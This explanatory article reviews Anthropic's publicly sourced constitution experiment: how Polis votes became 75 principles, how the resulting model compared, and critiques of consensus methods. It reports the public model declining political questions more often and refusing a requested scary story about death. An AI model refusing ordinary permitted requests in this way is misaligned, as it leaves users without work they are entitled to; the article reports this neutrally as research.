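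The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population on age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. They could not balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so a typical person voted on about 14% of the remaining statements. The researchers used the standard Polis method, which would have filled most of the table of votes with averages before sorting people into groups.

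The analysis found two groups. A chart in the paper gives them 708 and 386 members, which add up to more than the number of participants, so their exact sizes are unclear. The groups agreed on most statements. The median statement scored 0.70, equivalent to about 84% support in each group.

#### From statements to principles

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded the results as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

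The public constitution had 75 principles and shared about half of its concepts with Anthropic's existing constitution. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The score does protect a minority if the clustering groups its members together. With two groups, a statement could reach 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed. If the smaller group contained a third of the participants, 28% of its members, or about 9% of everyone, could have blocked a statement that all the others supported. But if the same 9% had been spread evenly across both groups, the statement would have scored 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.83 and passed. A religious minority with members in both groups would therefore have had little protection.

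#### How the public model compared

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and math, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. The standard model led by 22 Elo points on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, but the difference was barely significant.

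The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. This fits its constitution's emphasis on accessibility, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of any one principle. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

The public model's answers to OpinionQA were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer political questions more often. Both opinion groups supported the model's principles, but that didn't make its answers more representative of their political opinions. People who want a neutral assistant may still prefer a model that avoids these questions.

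#### What the groups disagreed about

Two conflicting statements did not enter the constitution because the groups did not agree on them. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution therefore contains no direct guidance on that conflict.

Other contested subjects disappeared too. The researchers had marked eight of their 21 seed statements as potentially controversial, and only the one about conspiracy theories has a close counterpart among the 75 principles. The statements about protecting free speech, prioritizing marginalized communities and supporting democracy have none.

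Users will still ask a chatbot about these subjects, and how it responds will depend on the rest of its training, over which the participants had no say. Huang and colleagues also left it to the model to resolve conflicts between the principles that did pass. A developer who wanted public guidance on the contested questions would need another procedure, such as a vote, a discussion aimed at compromise, or a setting that users control.

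Agreement can also produce rules that some users dislike. One principle favors the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined, while the standard model began to tell one.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a new constitution for all the mainline Claude models available for general use. Some specialized models don't fully fit it. Anthropic has thus kept to one constitution for the general public instead of writing one for each group.

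Polis has continued to spread and change. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, lists a version for the UK Department for Education from 2025 and 2026. By August 2026, the Finnish platform Voxit and another platform, Agora, had replaced Polis's calculations with other software. How to draw a map and divide it into clusters in a way that fairly represents participants is still an open problem, according to *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026).

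### Early voters and the map

People who vote early don't see statements added later unless they return, and the earliest statements have the most time to collect votes. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results sensitive to the order in which people arrive. To compensate, Polis shows new statements more often. A statement with no votes has 81 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with a great many votes, but only four times the weight once it has 15 votes.

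Gelauff's study of 119 conversations suggests that the problem remains. Participants had access to less than half of the statements. Gelauff also found that the final groups cannot be reproduced from the votes. The software starts each new k-means calculation from the previous result, and the starting point affects the outcome, so the same votes in a different order might produce different groups.

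Gelauff recommends that organizers analyze all the votes again once a conversation closes. This would remove the effect of earlier calculations, but could not supply the votes that early participants never had a chance to cast. Huang and colleagues published the data and calculations from the Anthropic project, so other researchers can test whether dividing the participants differently would have changed the constitution. Huang's team thinks the seed statements made little difference, because participants ended up with 275 statements to vote on.

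### Showing people their group

Polis can show participants the map, with an outline around each group. Someone who learns which group they belong to might start voting with it or seeing the other group as opponents. Polis's developers hoped instead that showing people their own position alongside points of agreement would help them make progress on deadlocked issues.

There is little direct evidence for either view. Small and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no study had examined how the display affects people's behavior in a conversation. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomized trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from a different voting-based method than by Polis's, but the trial does not show whether the groups hardened. The experiments with partisan chatbots don't settle the question either, because their participants already knew which party they supported. A direct test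 would be to show the map to a random half of participants and compare how the two halves vote afterward.

Organizers can avoid part of the risk by hiding the map, because the software can calculate group-informed consensus without showing anyone their group. But the groups often become public later. Gelauff notes that organizers' reports, news stories and research papers routinely lead with the number of groups, as if it were a discovery about the public.

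### Whether consensus favors bland statements

A statement can win broad support because it commits nobody to anything. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) argues that such agreement can create "illusions of consensus". Connor examined an experiment in which Polis's developers asked Claude to write statements that residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, would likely agree on. One was that, despite some disagreements, everyone wants a safe and thriving community. The researchers couldn't test these statements on residents.

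But the statements residents had written and widely supported were much more specific. Residents voted 612 to 29 for improving traffic flow, especially on Scottsville Road, and 509 to 23 for having officials abstain from voting on projects they have connections to. The blandness here came from the language model's writing, not from the residents' votes.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested the objection more systematically in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They measured how much raters disagreed about whether a statement would permit particular actions. If a share x of raters think it permits an action, the ambiguity score for that action is 4x(1 − x), which is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone agrees. They expected vaguer statements to attract broader support, but found no such relationship in two large public discussions. Vagueness seemed to weaken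 strong agreement without winning over opponents. However, a language model simulated the raters, so the measure may miss some ways real people interpret a statement.

The public constitution still contains some very vague principles, such as choosing the response that is "most worthwhile", "most acceptable" or has "the most good qualities". Anthropic's existing constitution was often vague too, for example in its references to what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say.

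Both groups also supported a more substantial principle, giving balanced information that reflects all sides, but they may have had different ideas about which sides to include. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. Models can also differ in this way, and Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which different systems applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time. Asking participants to judge actual answers as well as principles would reveal some of these disagreements before training begins.
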